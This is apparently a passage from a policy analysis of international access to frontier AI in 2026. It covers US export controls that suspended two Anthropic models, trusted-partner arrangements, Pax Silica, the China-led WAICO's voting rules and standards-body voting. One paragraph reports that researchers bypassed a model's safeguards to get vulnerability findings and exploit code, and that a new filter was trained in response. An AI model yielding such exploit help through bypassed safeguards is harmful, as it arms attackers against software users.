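Three days later, the government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said that the order covered people inside the United States and its own foreign employees. It had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, so it switched off both models for everyone. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model for national security reasons.

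| Date | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | General public | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Nobody | Nobody |
| 26 June | Nobody | The government approves access for a group of American organisations |
| 30 June | Export controls lifted | Export controls lifted |
| 1 July | Public access returns worldwide | American group has access; Anthropic still negotiating for other partners |

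The controls lasted 18 days, which some reports rounded to two weeks and others to three. Fable 5 returned for ordinary users the day after the controls ended.

The order also affected people who had never opened an Anthropic account. A bank or software company may build a model into its own service through an API, so that its customers use the model without knowing it. The National Law Review advised companies to look for these connections, because a connection that automatically switches to the newest model could stop working or give a foreign employee access that is forbidden. Countries that rent AI through local companies are exposed to American orders in the same way.

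### What stayed closed in July

Press reports from early July differ on who could use Mythos 5. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reported that the government had lifted the ban on both models and that Anthropic could restore its customers' access. NDTV's *US Lifts Export Ban On Anthropic's Fable 5* described the position of foreign Mythos 5 users as still undefined.

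Both reports can be true, because ending the export controls did not entitle anyone to use Mythos 5. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic announced that the controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had ended, but it had restored Mythos 5 only for the American group approved on 26 June. It was still coordinating with the government to restore access for other American and foreign partners. According to a one-line update on 1 July, access to both models "is now restored", but the update does not specify for whom. It seems unlikely that every foreign partner had access a day after the announcement, especially since European officials were still asking for it.

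Sources also conflict on whether the European Commission had access to Mythos 5. NDTV lists the Commission among the model's international users. But Ya Libnan's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, quotes a Commission spokesman who hoped to intensify talks with Anthropic to get access through Glasswing. This suggests that the Commission did not have access. NDTV may have confused it with ENISA, a separate EU agency.

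The early June expansion was for Mythos Preview, but the order covered only Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic said its other models would not be affected. A foreign organisation that already had Mythos Preview could therefore have kept using it during the shutdown, even though it had to wait for Mythos 5.

Anthropic's announcement and the reports from early July give no date for restoring foreign partners' access to Mythos 5. By September, a newer version, Mythos 5.1, was available only to approved Glasswing organisations. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic had not given the model to Britain's AI Security Institute for testing before release, although similar American organisations had received it. Anthropic did not explain why. OpenAI, by contrast, let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before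 its release.

British officials saw a wider protectionist shift among American companies. If the report is accurate, a country may lose access to a model because a company withholds it, even without a government order. The case concerned tests before release, though, so it doesn't show that British banks or hospitals lost access to Mythos.

### Trusted partners and Pax Silica

The Commerce Department's letter of 26 June allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to some "trusted partners", according to *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (CNA, 2026), a Reuters report. These were more than 100 American companies and institutions that operate or defend critical infrastructure. Nordqvist (2026) notes in *US clears limited return of Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model* that the government did not publicly explain how it chose them.

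G7 governments also discussed access for trusted partners, meaning countries or organisations approved to use a model that stays closed to others. If an allied country such as Germany were approved, its government could presumably decide which of its hospitals and power companies needed the model most, whereas if only organisations were approved, it would have to rely on the right ones being chosen.

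The trusted-partner arrangements of 2026 worked mainly in the second way. In September, Anthropic still gave Mythos 5.1 only to approved organisations in Glasswing. The November rule created no trusted-partner status for models and removed a Diffusion Rule control on exporting model weights. This loosened the written rules but did not rule out another order like the one in June. Ya Libnan reports that the Commerce Department can still withdraw access when it considers this appropriate.

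Omran Sharaf, a senior official in the Emirates' foreign ministry, told Axios that countries should include trusted partners when they design controls, so that those partners apply similar standards instead of having rules imposed on them. Glasswing, by contrast, lets an approved organisation use a model but gives it no say in the government's decision to withdraw that use.

Pax Silica, a supply-chain initiative, offers governments a formal partnership with the United States. Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea signed its declaration in December 2025, and Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India followed early in 2026. The EU and several European governments signed in late June, when their citizens were still barred from Fable 5 or had only just regained access.

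Signing Pax Silica does not seem to have brought Europe better access to models. Fable 5 came back on the same day for signatories and everyone else, and the Commission was still seeking Mythos about a week after the EU signed. The Commission had access to another cybersecurity model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, but the spokesman did not link this to Pax Silica. India and South Korea were in both Pax Silica and the Glasswing expansion, but the expansion also included organisations from France and Germany before the EU signed.

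Membership did not exempt countries from chip controls either. Singapore was among the first to sign the declaration and is now one of the five countries whose companies need licences. Israel signed at the same time, and its chip designers face new restrictions. The Emirates got favourable terms, but probably more because of their money and energy than because of the declaration, which Singapore also signed.

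European governments could still have good reasons to join Pax Silica. They need minerals and chips, and the United States needs Dutch machines, so both gain from closer cooperation. A.J. Bhadelia of the Canadian AI company Cohere told Axios that governments intended to take part, use American technology where they could and build alternatives to the rest. This seems a reasonable strategy for Germany or Japan, which can afford to build some alternatives, but a smaller country may have to accept whatever access the United States allows.

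### Security grounds and the charge of mercantilism

The American government defends its controls on security grounds, but critics see them as mercantilism, the use of state power to favour a country's own producers over foreign ones.

The security case for licensing chip exports is strong. If Epoch AI's estimate of chip smuggling into China is about right, the smuggling is large enough to weaken any export control. Chinese companies can also get computing abroad by legal or legally doubtful routes. Mondaq describes reports that one company's engineers carried 80 terabytes of data to Malaysia and trained models there on American chips. Requiring a licence for exports to Malaysia might make smuggling harder, while the worldwide limit on Chinese customers applies to this kind of training abroad wherever the data centre is.

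The exemption for American companies is harder to justify. It has a security advantage, because American prosecutors can reach a parent company in Seattle more easily than one in Kuala Lumpur. But a Malaysian company might accept inspections, location checks and heavy penalties that would reduce the risk just as much. The exemption for preapproved entities in the Emirates shows that BIS is willing to distinguish between foreign companies. If BIS extended that exemption to any data-centre company that passed an audit, it could address the security objection without giving American cloud companies a lead in Southeast Asia and Brazil.

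The cyber case for restricting access was weaker for Fable 5, at least on the public evidence. The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed the safeguards and got Fable 5 to identify some vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could produce the same exploit. If that is right, barring a Kenyan programmer from Fable 5 gave little protection, because the programmer could use Kimi instead.

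Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, and the government may have had information it did not publish. The government's letter gave the company no details of the security concern. But Anthropic compared named models on specific tasks, so others could check at least that part of its claim.

Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic says it finds and exploits vulnerabilities more effectively than any other model, so limiting its users would be prudent even if no country wanted a commercial advantage. But nationality is a crude way to choose them. The order excluded a Canadian employee of Anthropic whose job might be to make the model safer, but did not apply to an American with no security training.

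To restore access to Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless requests. It also promised the US government earlier access to new models, faster warnings about misuse and computing power for joint research. These measures might make foreign users safer too, but their governments had no part in negotiating them. A foreign hospital could have met every reasonable security condition and still had to wait for Anthropic and the Commerce Department to agree.

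In a post quoted in ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick mentions "alignment across the US Government", which probably means agreement among officials. Fortune (2026) instead describes him as writing that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's alignment with American interests, which would support the charge of mercantilism. Lutnick did add the aim of strengthening America's leadership in AI, so he was not thinking only about cyberattacks.

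Simple mercantilism also fails to explain why the government would shut an American company out of its foreign markets. Anthropic's American customers lost access to its newest product too, and chip controls reduce Nvidia's potential sales. Some observers told NDTV that the June order was political revenge for Anthropic's refusal in February to let the Pentagon use its AI without limits on surveillance and weapons. But *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI, which had a better relationship with the White House, to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. That makes revenge less convincing, although OpenAI got a request before release while Anthropic got an order after it.

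Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist and White House adviser, gives a more plausible account. He says officials are divided between those who want to spread American AI everywhere, so that China does not set the rules, and those who want to hold back the most dangerous models. Andreessen favours spreading it and says his side is losing. If he is right, American policy has both a commercial motive for exporting AI and a security motive for restricting it, and allies' access may depend on which is stronger at the time.

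A long restriction could also encourage other countries to turn away from American AI. Solicitors Journal's *What Anthropic’s model shutdown means for AI law and contracts* (2026) compares the order to American limits on exporting encryption in the 1990s. Strong encryption spread anyway, and the limits eventually hurt American companies without making the country safer. Frontier models are easier to control than encryption, because developers keep the weights on their own servers and most users lack the hardware to run them, but the comparison fits better as open models improve. According to the article, the EU is likely to see the shutdown as support for a proposed law meant to keep its access to important AI from depending on foreign governments.

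### Whether an international vote would have helped

Allies might have done better in June under Forethought's proposed consortium, which would require two thirds of the votes to deploy a model. If withdrawing a model required the same majority, and all shares had been sold and carried votes, the United States could not have shut out foreign users without support from other shareholders. All eight smaller founders had organisations with Mythos access or a place in the June expansion, so they would have had a strong reason to oppose a ban based on nationality.

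A veto like this protects access only where access is the default. If each release had needed a vote, the United States could have used its veto to block the release of Mythos 5. Its own organisations would also have lost access, unless the rules allowed members to make domestic exceptions.

A rule against discrimination, like Intelsat's equal rates, might have worked even without votes. For models, it would have forbidden the original order against foreign nationals, but not Anthropic's decision to switch off the models for everyone. It would also have prevented the government from approving Mythos 5 for American organisations alone on 26 June. The government could still have set strict security requirements, as long as German and American power companies could meet them on the same terms. Officials would probably be less willing to prolong a shutdown if their own country's power companies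 had to wait too.

In a cyber emergency, a leading state may need to stop a model within hours, before an international vote could be held, and it may be unable to show its evidence to 20 other governments. An international body could allow this for a fixed period, after which access would return unless two thirds of the votes supported an extension. With a 14-day limit, the June suspension would have ended on 26 June unless extended, the same day the US government restored access for American organisations. If the danger was real, the government would have had those two weeks to persuade some of its allies to vote for an extension.

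Singapore and Malaysia would gain less from the votes on models that Forethought proposes, because neither is a founder. Their main problem is getting permission to buy chips, and under the draft treaty a country that did not join might be unable to buy frontier chips at all. A published standard under which any buyer could qualify, whatever its parent company's nationality, would help them more. A right to leave the list of restricted countries once they met the standard, unless a large majority voted to keep them on it, would also help them more.

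Because of its location, Kenya currently needs no American licence to buy chips, so it can buy as many as it can pay for, provided it doesn't serve too many restricted customers. Under Forethought's plan, it would seem to give up that right in exchange for paid access to some models and a tiny share of the profits. If Kenya wants to build its own small data centre, the present American rules may be better, though BIS could add Kenya to its list next year. If it mainly needs a reliable model for its schools and clinics, a treaty right to continued access could be worth more than permission to buy chips.

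Any such right would have to bind the American government, which can give orders to Anthropic whatever an international body decides. Allies could make a suspension harder by holding a usable copy of the weights in their own data centres. Britain and Germany might bargain for a copy, while Kenya would more likely need a partner willing to run the model for it and promise not to cut off access.

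## The World AI Cooperation Organization: wide membership led by China

Kenya might look to China for such a partner. On 16 July 2026, Kenya and 28 other countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). China had proposed the organisation a year earlier, on the same day as a plan for AI governance. The plan, which Xinhua's *China’s Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) prints in full, describes AI as an international public good. Any state can join WAICO and each member has one vote, so Kenya formally has as much voting power as China.

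### The founding agreement

Russia's foreign ministry has published the text of the WAICO agreement. Sytnik summarises its main rules in *Интеллектуальное большинство*, an article for the Russian newspaper Kommersant. WAICO has a Council of member states and a secretariat, and it deals only with civilian uses of AI. The Council tries to decide by consensus, but if it can't, a two-thirds majority is enough.

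China counts 38 founding members, including states that signed after the ceremony. If all of them vote, a decision needs 26 votes and any 13 members can block it. China would need 12 allies to block a decision, whereas the United States can block the IMF's most important decisions alone. Thirteen African countries have signed, so they could block a decision if they voted together.

These votes cover only what WAICO itself does. If the Council voted 37 to 1 that China should supply Kenya with chips, Kenya would have no way to enforce the decision, because members settle disputes by consultation and the agreement does not provide for compulsory arbitration.

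Commentators discussed votes for companies and tiers of membership in 2025, but Sytnik's summary includes neither, apart from an observer status that Bangladesh has chosen. The members are states, though companies can give money. The title "founding member" seems to be mostly an honour, since countries that signed two weeks late also received it.

The summary doesn't cover amendments, observers' rights or the number of ratifications needed for the agreement to take effect. The amendment rule matters most for lock-in. Under a two-thirds rule, the other members could in principle move the headquarters out of Shanghai against China's wishes, but under a unanimity rule China could keep it there indefinitely.

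China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November 2026 (Beijing Daily, *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定*, 2026), making China the first member to do so. Russia's government followed on 18 November (Vesti.ru, *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*). Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* says that the agreement takes effect on 26 November, but it gives the same date for the Russian decree, so the two dates may be mixed up.

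### Who joined and who stayed out

360.ru's *Россия и КНР создали организацию по сотрудничеству в области ИИ* names the first 29 countries, though it lists "Congo" without saying which one. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) names eight more that signed at the end of July. The two lists total 37 countries, one fewer than China's count.

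| Region | Signed on 16 July | Signed on 30 or 31 July |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Congo, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Georgia, Iran, Vietnam |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
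| Europe | Belarus, Russia, Serbia | None |

Most of these are middle-income countries. A few are rich, such as Brunei and Oman, and others are among the world's poorest, such as Mozambique and Sudan. By a rough count, they have 40% of the world's people, compared with 9% for the nine founders of Forethought's consortium. More than two-fifths of the people in these countries live in China.

No G7 or EU country signed, nor did South Korea. The Rio Times' *Brazil Joins China-Led AI Body WAICO as US Stays Out* notes that Australia is also absent. More surprisingly, four of the 11 BRICS members stayed out: India, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Sytnik points out that the Emirates had already joined Pax Silica and that Saudi Arabia is building its data centres through agreements with American companies. She thinks India itself wants to represent the Global South. Singapore was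 still considering its invitation.

WAICO's members include many of the countries that need AI from others but few of those that could help supply it. Apart from China, no member hosts a frontier developer. None of the places Belfield considers essential to the chip supply chain has joined, and neither have the two Gulf states with the most money and energy for data centres.

Several members also have ties elsewhere. Kenya, South Africa and Kazakhstan signed the Finnish and Norwegian appeal for control of frontier models. The Rio Times describes Brazil's membership as a hedge, because the country is also preparing an AI law similar to the EU's. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, an American partnership, in June, a month before it signed the WAICO agreement. WAICO's rules allow membership in both, but the draft American letter on "duplicative initiatives" suggests that Washington might not. If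 American officials send the letter, Kazakhstan may have to choose between its vote in WAICO and its place in Pax Silica.

### Promises and deliveries

President Xi Jinping made most of the specific promises in July, the day after the signing. He offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026). He also promised cooperation with the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, the Arab League and the African Union. Sytnik adds that China plans to set up AI application centres with regional groups and to give 30 countries a weather-warning system called MAZU.

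If 130 developing countries shared the training places equally, each would get fewer than 40. That could still help a small health ministry with no AI specialists, but it wouldn't give a country the staff to train its own models.

China made these offers to developing countries generally, not only to WAICO members. Egypt didn't sign the agreement, but it belongs to the Arab League and the African Union and could benefit through either. A Kenyan student and an Egyptian student might attend the same course in Shanghai, even though only Kenya has a vote in WAICO.

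The conference at which Xi spoke also closed with agreements on AI projects worth about $6 billion. Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) reports that all 32 projects are in Shanghai. They may bring business to the city, but they do not provide compute to WAICO's members.

Four months after the signing, WAICO was still being set up. On 9 November a foreign ministry spokesman said China would work to get the organisation running and concentrate on practical cooperation with the Global South (Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026)). Anything developing countries received from China before then came from its government or companies, without a vote in the Council.

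### Whether members get chips or models

The organisation's stated aims include wider access to AI technology and services. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a notice from a group of mostly post-Soviet communications authorities, lists its main functions as aligning technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source software. Sytnik adds training, joint projects and help matching supply with demand. None of this gives a member a right to a set number of chips or to a particular model. Intelsat's treaty, by contrast, entitled even its smallest members to the same rates as the largest.

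China may also have few chips to spare, because its share of the world's compute is small and its own companies need it. At the July conference Huawei presented the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, a system that links many of its chips for large data centres, so Chinese hardware might become an alternative to American chips for WAICO's members. For now, countries that join WAICO do not get Chinese chips as a result, nor do they automatically lose access to American ones, since the November 2026 chip rule sets strict terms for some founders, such as Brazil, but not for Kenya.

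Models are different, because anyone can download many of the best Chinese ones. Around the time of the signing, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters (weights), according to a headline in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. An Indian or German company can download it as easily as a Kenyan one, so membership does not improve access to open models.

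The main obstacle is hardware. If each parameter takes four bits, the weights of Kimi K3 fill

2.8 trillion × 4 bits ÷ 8 = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1,400 gigabytes.

An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a single copy of the model needs at least 18 chips, which would cost about $540,000 at $30,000 each. Serving many users at once would take more chips. WAICO could help by paying for a shared data centre in East Africa or adapting the model to Swahili, but it has not promised either.

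WAICO membership could become more valuable if China stopped its companies from publishing their strongest models. It might do so for security reasons, since a Chinese model that finds weaknesses in software is as dangerous as an American one, and developers can't restrict an open model to approved users. Copies already downloaded would keep working, but countries that relied on them would slowly fall behind. China could then offer its newest models to friendly governments, perhaps through WAICO.

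Such a limit would be awkward for Beijing, because Xi spoke in July against stretching the idea of national security in AI, and free models win Chinese companies users abroad. But members can't rely on that to prevent a limit. They would do better to ask now, while the models are free, for a written commitment that any future limit would apply equally to all members and wouldn't interrupt services already in use. WAICO could adopt this as policy by a two-thirds vote, but it would have little effect unless China agreed.

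### The study of two logics of membership

*World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) compares the proposed organisation with 14 other bodies, laws and declarations on AI. The researchers, most of them at Tsinghua University in Beijing, finished their draft in June, before the treaty existed.

One analysis distinguishes two ways of deciding which states can join an international AI body. The first requires members to share certain values, such as democracy and human rights. The Global Partnership on AI, a group of mostly rich countries founded in 2020, works this way. It has fewer members, but they can agree on more. The second requires only that a member be a sovereign state, so more countries can join, though they may agree on very little. WAICO takes the second approach and makes economic development its main purpose.

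The researchers score how strongly each founding document emphasises various principles, giving each 0, 0.5 or 1, and combine five of the scores into an index:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

The index ranges from −2 to +3. A second score measures how open membership is, from 0 for a closed club to 1 for a universal body. A third score, for formalisation, gives one point each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership.

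| | Entry | Orientation | Breadth | Formalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO, as proposed | Any state | +2.0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| China's 2023 governance initiative | Any state | +1.5 | 1.00 | 1 |
| UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics | Any state | +1.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| UN dialogue and scientific panel | Any state | 0.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| BRICS statement on AI | Club | +2.0 | 0.40 | 1 |
| Global Partnership on AI | Shared values | −1.0 | 0.50 | 4 |
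| EU AI Act | Regional | −2.0 | 0.33 | 5 |

Guey and colleagues conclude that only WAICO and China's 2023 initiative combine universal membership with an emphasis on sovereignty and development. The initiative was a declaration, so WAICO would be the first organisation to do so.

This depends on a half-point difference, the smallest the scale allows. A document that fully emphasised all five principles would score 3 − 2 = +1. UNESCO, which is also open to every state, has that score, and China's initiative is half a point higher. A second reader who judged one principle differently could therefore put UNESCO in the same position. The researchers acknowledge that they have not yet tested whether different readers would give the same scores.

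The link between entry rules and values may also partly reflect how the two are measured. The four bodies in the full study that require shared values average −1.25 on the index, and the four open to any state average about +1.1. But a founding document that refers to human rights is more likely both to be classed as requiring shared values and to score highly on rights. In addition, two of the four open bodies are Chinese proposals.

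WAICO's low score for formalisation is already out of date. The treaty provides a charter, voting rules and a defined membership, which would raise the score to 3. The score would rise to 5 once the secretariat and budget were in place.

The study makes three predictions that the list of members can now test:

- WAICO would attract mostly developing countries absent from Western-led bodies. It did.
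- It would set no political or values-based condition for joining. Tehran Times' *Iran becomes a founding member of WAICO* says the agreement contains none, and the range of members, from Brazil to Belarus, fits this.
- Few members would also belong to the Global Partnership on AI. At least three do, Brazil, Senegal and Serbia, but most don't.

These results support the study's description of WAICO, but they do little to show that the entry rule explains who joined. Countries may have joined because they have good relations with China. India's absence is some evidence for this simpler explanation. India is a developing country that cares a lot about sovereignty, and WAICO would not have asked it to change its political system, but it stayed out of an organisation led by its rival.

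The scores measure what founding documents emphasise, so they also can't show how much influence Kenya would have or whether it would get any compute. Guey and colleagues think WAICO will most likely help developing countries form common positions to take to the UN and other forums, which they call "a caucus with an address". That is a plausible use for equal votes, and it doesn't require China to give anything away.

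### A seat for states absent elsewhere

The best argument for WAICO is that most of its members have little say anywhere else. The UN count cited earlier shows how many countries other AI initiatives leave out. In the Tsinghua study, development is the main concern in none of the eight Western and like-minded cases but in six of the other seven. At the July conference, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that a handful of countries or companies should not govern AI and that every nation needs a seat at the table. He called WAICO a "natural development" of China's earlier initiative, according to the Chinese state media report *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (Xinhua, 2026).

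Members have practical reasons for joining too. Kazakhstan wanted to exchange experience, build capacity and narrow the technology gap, according to Zakon.kz's *Казахстан стал учредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества по искусственному интеллекту*. Russia hoped to sell its AI abroad, according to a deputy prime minister in Interfax's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в сфере ИИ*. Kenya might find it easier to get a hearing among 38 members than among the UN's 193, particularly if the African members coordinate.

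The UN already gives every state a seat and has begun its own dialogue on AI governance. Sytnik argues in WAICO's favour that the UN can agree on principles but doesn't distribute chips, cloud capacity or rights to models. This is fair, but it is less persuasive as a case for WAICO because WAICO has so far undertaken only to coordinate and assist, not to distribute these resources.

### Influence without extra votes

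The main argument against WAICO is that China could lead it without having more votes than any other member. Most of the evidence for this comes from Sytnik's account of the treaty. She belongs to a Russian expert council on BRICS and writes from a country that has joined, so her doubts are unlikely to come from Western hostility to China.

Her first concern is who prepares the decisions. The secretariat will be in Shanghai, and the Chinese government, as depositary, keeps the official text and receives ratifications. Members are supposed to consider regional balance when they choose the Council's chair and the secretariat's staff, but there is no fixed rotation. A state with three diplomats covering all of AI policy will often have to vote on drafts others have written. The United States had a similar advantage in Intelsat's early years, when COMSAT managed the system. Hosting alone doesn't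 prove control, though. The UN is based in New York, and its General Assembly regularly votes against the United States.

Money could matter more. Members pay annual contributions, but WAICO may also accept voluntary funds from states, companies and individuals if the Council approves. The treaty sets no limit on one donor's share, requires no public register of donations and has no separate procedure for conflicts of interest. If each of the 38 members paid $100,000 a year, for a total of $3.8 million, and one Chinese technology company gave $10 million, the company would provide 72% of the income without having a vote. Thirteen members could block the donation, but they would then have to justify the loss of training courses to the other members.

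Technical expertise is the third source of influence. WAICO aims to help align AI standards, but its treaty creates no permanent independent panel to advise on them. Members with few engineers would probably rely on Chinese experts, and Sytnik describes a long-standing Chinese policy of writing national requirements into contracts and aid programmes. If Kenya built its hospital systems to a standard that mainly Chinese companies met, changing suppliers later could be expensive, even if Kenya had voted freely for the standard. The older standards bodies have much the same problem, even though their members have equal votes.

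WAICO has no record of decisions yet, so these are only opportunities for influence, and the poorer members could close some of them early. They could agree to approve large gifts only if WAICO keeps a public register and caps income from any one country and its companies at, say, a quarter of the total. They could also ask for an independent technical panel with members from every region. The 13 African states have enough votes to hold up other business until the Council agrees, provided that none of them needs a favour from Beijing more than it needs the reform. Studies of IMF lending suggest that this condition is hard to meet, and China can hand out training places and technology without asking the Council.

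## Standards bodies: equal votes, unequal participation

In the bodies that write technical standards, countries with few engineers vote on texts that others have drafted, which is the same difficulty WAICO's smaller members face. A technical standard is a published set of requirements or test methods, such as the steps a company should take to find and reduce the risks of an AI system. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write many of the most widely used standards, and each country has one vote. Most standards are voluntary, but following one can become a condition for selling a product, winning a contract or getting a licence.

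### How a voluntary standard becomes a requirement

ISO/IEC 42001 describes how an organisation should manage AI, including how to assign responsibility and assess risks. SC 42, the AI subcommittee of ISO and IEC's joint information technology committee (JTC 1), set up an advisory group on such a standard in October 2019. It approved a study justifying the standard in April 2020 and a project plan that October (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024). In 2022 it agreed to hold a ballot on a companion standard for the auditors who would certify companies. ISO published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023, and JTC 1's *Strategic Business Plan* (2025) reports that it has received widespread attention from industry and governments.

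The standard excludes suppliers only when buyers require certification. Suppose a German hospital group buys diagnostic software only from certified companies, and an audit costs $20,000. That is 0.1% of a year's revenue for a supplier earning $20 million, but 10% for a Nairobi start-up earning $200,000. If Kenya has no accredited auditor, the start-up may also have to pay to fly one in. Without the certificate, it could not bid, even if its software were just as safe.

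A law can have a similar effect without making a standard compulsory. The European Union's regulation on standards (2012) names CEN, CENELEC and ETSI as the bodies that adopt European standards. If a product follows a harmonised standard, which one of these bodies writes at the European Commission's request, the authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A company can prove compliance in another way, but it then has to make the case itself, which usually costs more.

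ISO/IEC 42001 does not carry this presumption on its own. The EU's AI Act requires some companies to have a quality-management system, and the joint AI committee of CEN and CENELEC drafted a separate standard, 18286, for such systems. The Act aims to protect people from unsafe products, while ISO/IEC 42001 is mainly about how an organisation runs itself. A Kenyan company with an ISO certificate may therefore need to do more work before it can sell high-risk AI in Europe, under a standard on which Kenya had no vote.

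Under World Trade Organization rules, governments must also base technical regulations on relevant international standards where they can. This helps exporters, who might otherwise face a different test in every market. But it also means that ISO standards can shape the laws of countries that took no part in writing those standards.

Chip exporters could also require buyers to be certified to a standard, much as Belfield's agency would certify countries for imports, but the standards body itself cannot impose that condition. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* points out that standards do not determine who must comply, who inspects or what the penalties are. Governments and buyers decide these things, so a vote in ISO would not help Malaysia if the United States made an ISO certificate a condition for buying chips.

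### Voting in SC 42

ISO's members are national standards institutes, one per country. An institute can join SC 42 as a participating member, which is expected to vote and contribute to meetings, or as an observer, which receives documents and may comment. At the end of 2020, ISO counted 31 participating members and 16 observers.

For most decisions, the ISO/IEC Directives require a simple majority of the participating members that vote. A draft standard passes only if at least two thirds of the participating members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Any national institute can vote on the draft, even if it never joined the committee.

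If all 31 participating members of 2020 voted and nobody else did, eight objections (26%) would be enough to stop a draft. No country could do this alone. On paper, this gives a small state a far better position than it would have in the IMF or in Forethought's consortium.

But a vote against a draft counts only if it comes with technical reasons. An institute without AI specialists can vote yes without understanding the draft, but to vote no it has to explain what is wrong. The vote also comes after several years of drafting, by which time members have settled most of the choices.

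### Who takes part and who leads

Attendance at JTC 1, SC 42's parent committee, gives a rough idea of who takes part, although SC 42's own membership will differ somewhat. The table sorts the countries at two JTC 1 meetings (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024; ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2025) into the World Bank's July 2024 income groups. The last column does the same for the leaders of SC 42's working groups.

| Income group | Participating members, JTC 1 meeting of May 2024 | Observers, JTC 1 meeting of May 2025 | Leaders of SC 42's working groups, November 2024 |
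|---|---|---|---|
| High | 19 | 1 | 11 |
| Upper-middle | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Lower-middle | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Low | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The three lower-middle-income participants were India, Lebanon and Zimbabwe, and the two low-income observers were Ethiopia and Rwanda. In 2024, Iceland was the only observer.

SC 42's chair, Wael William Diab, is American. He has held the post since JTC 1 set up the committee, and ISO lists him as chair until the end of 2027. ANSI, the American standards institute, runs the secretariat. Convenors from Canada, the United States, Ireland, Japan and China lead the five main working groups. SC 42 shares its other groups with committees on subjects such as software and language, and most convenors of these joint groups come from Europe, Japan or Australia. One is from South Africa but represents the partner committee, so the Chinese convenor is the only one representing SC 42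 who comes from outside the high-income countries.

The project editors, who manage the text of each standard, were only slightly more varied. In October 2020 SC 42 reappointed editors for 11 projects. Britain had four, Germany and France two each, and India, Japan and China one each.

Some organisations take part without a vote. ISO lists 25 with the broadest kind of access, including the World Trade Organization and UNESCO. Eight are European, such as the European Trade Union Confederation, but none is a regional body from Africa, Asia or Latin America.

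### Weighted votes in CEN and CENELEC

CEN and CENELEC each have members from 34 countries: the 27 EU states, Norway, Iceland, Britain, Türkiye, Switzerland, Serbia and North Macedonia. They decide many matters by simple majority, but approving a European standard takes a weighted vote. Under CEN-CENELEC's *Internal Regulations* (2026), a standard passes in CEN if at least 55% of the members voting support it and the supporters' countries have at least 65% of the combined population of all the countries voting.

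For standards that the EU has requested, CEN counts the votes twice, once for all members and once for the 29 in the European Economic Area (the EU, Norway and Iceland). If the results differ, the second count decides the outcome. CEN-CENELEC's *Voting policy* explains that the two bodies adapted their rules to comply with a 2022 EU regulation.

The population test gives large countries a lot of blocking power. Germany, France and Italy have

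(83.5 + 68.5 + 59.0) ÷ 456.2 = 46%

of the 29 countries' population. The other 26 have only 54%, so the three could stop a standard that all the others supported. Germany and France alone, with 33.3%, would fall just short.

CENELEC uses fixed voting weights that favour small countries. Germany has 29 votes and Malta three, although Germany has about 145 times as many people. A standard needs a simple majority of members and 71% of the weighted votes. Germany, France and Italy together hold 87 of the 29 countries' 333 votes, or 26%, which is not enough to block a standard. CEN and CENELEC have a joint committee for AI, so the voting rule for each standard depends on which of them leads the work.

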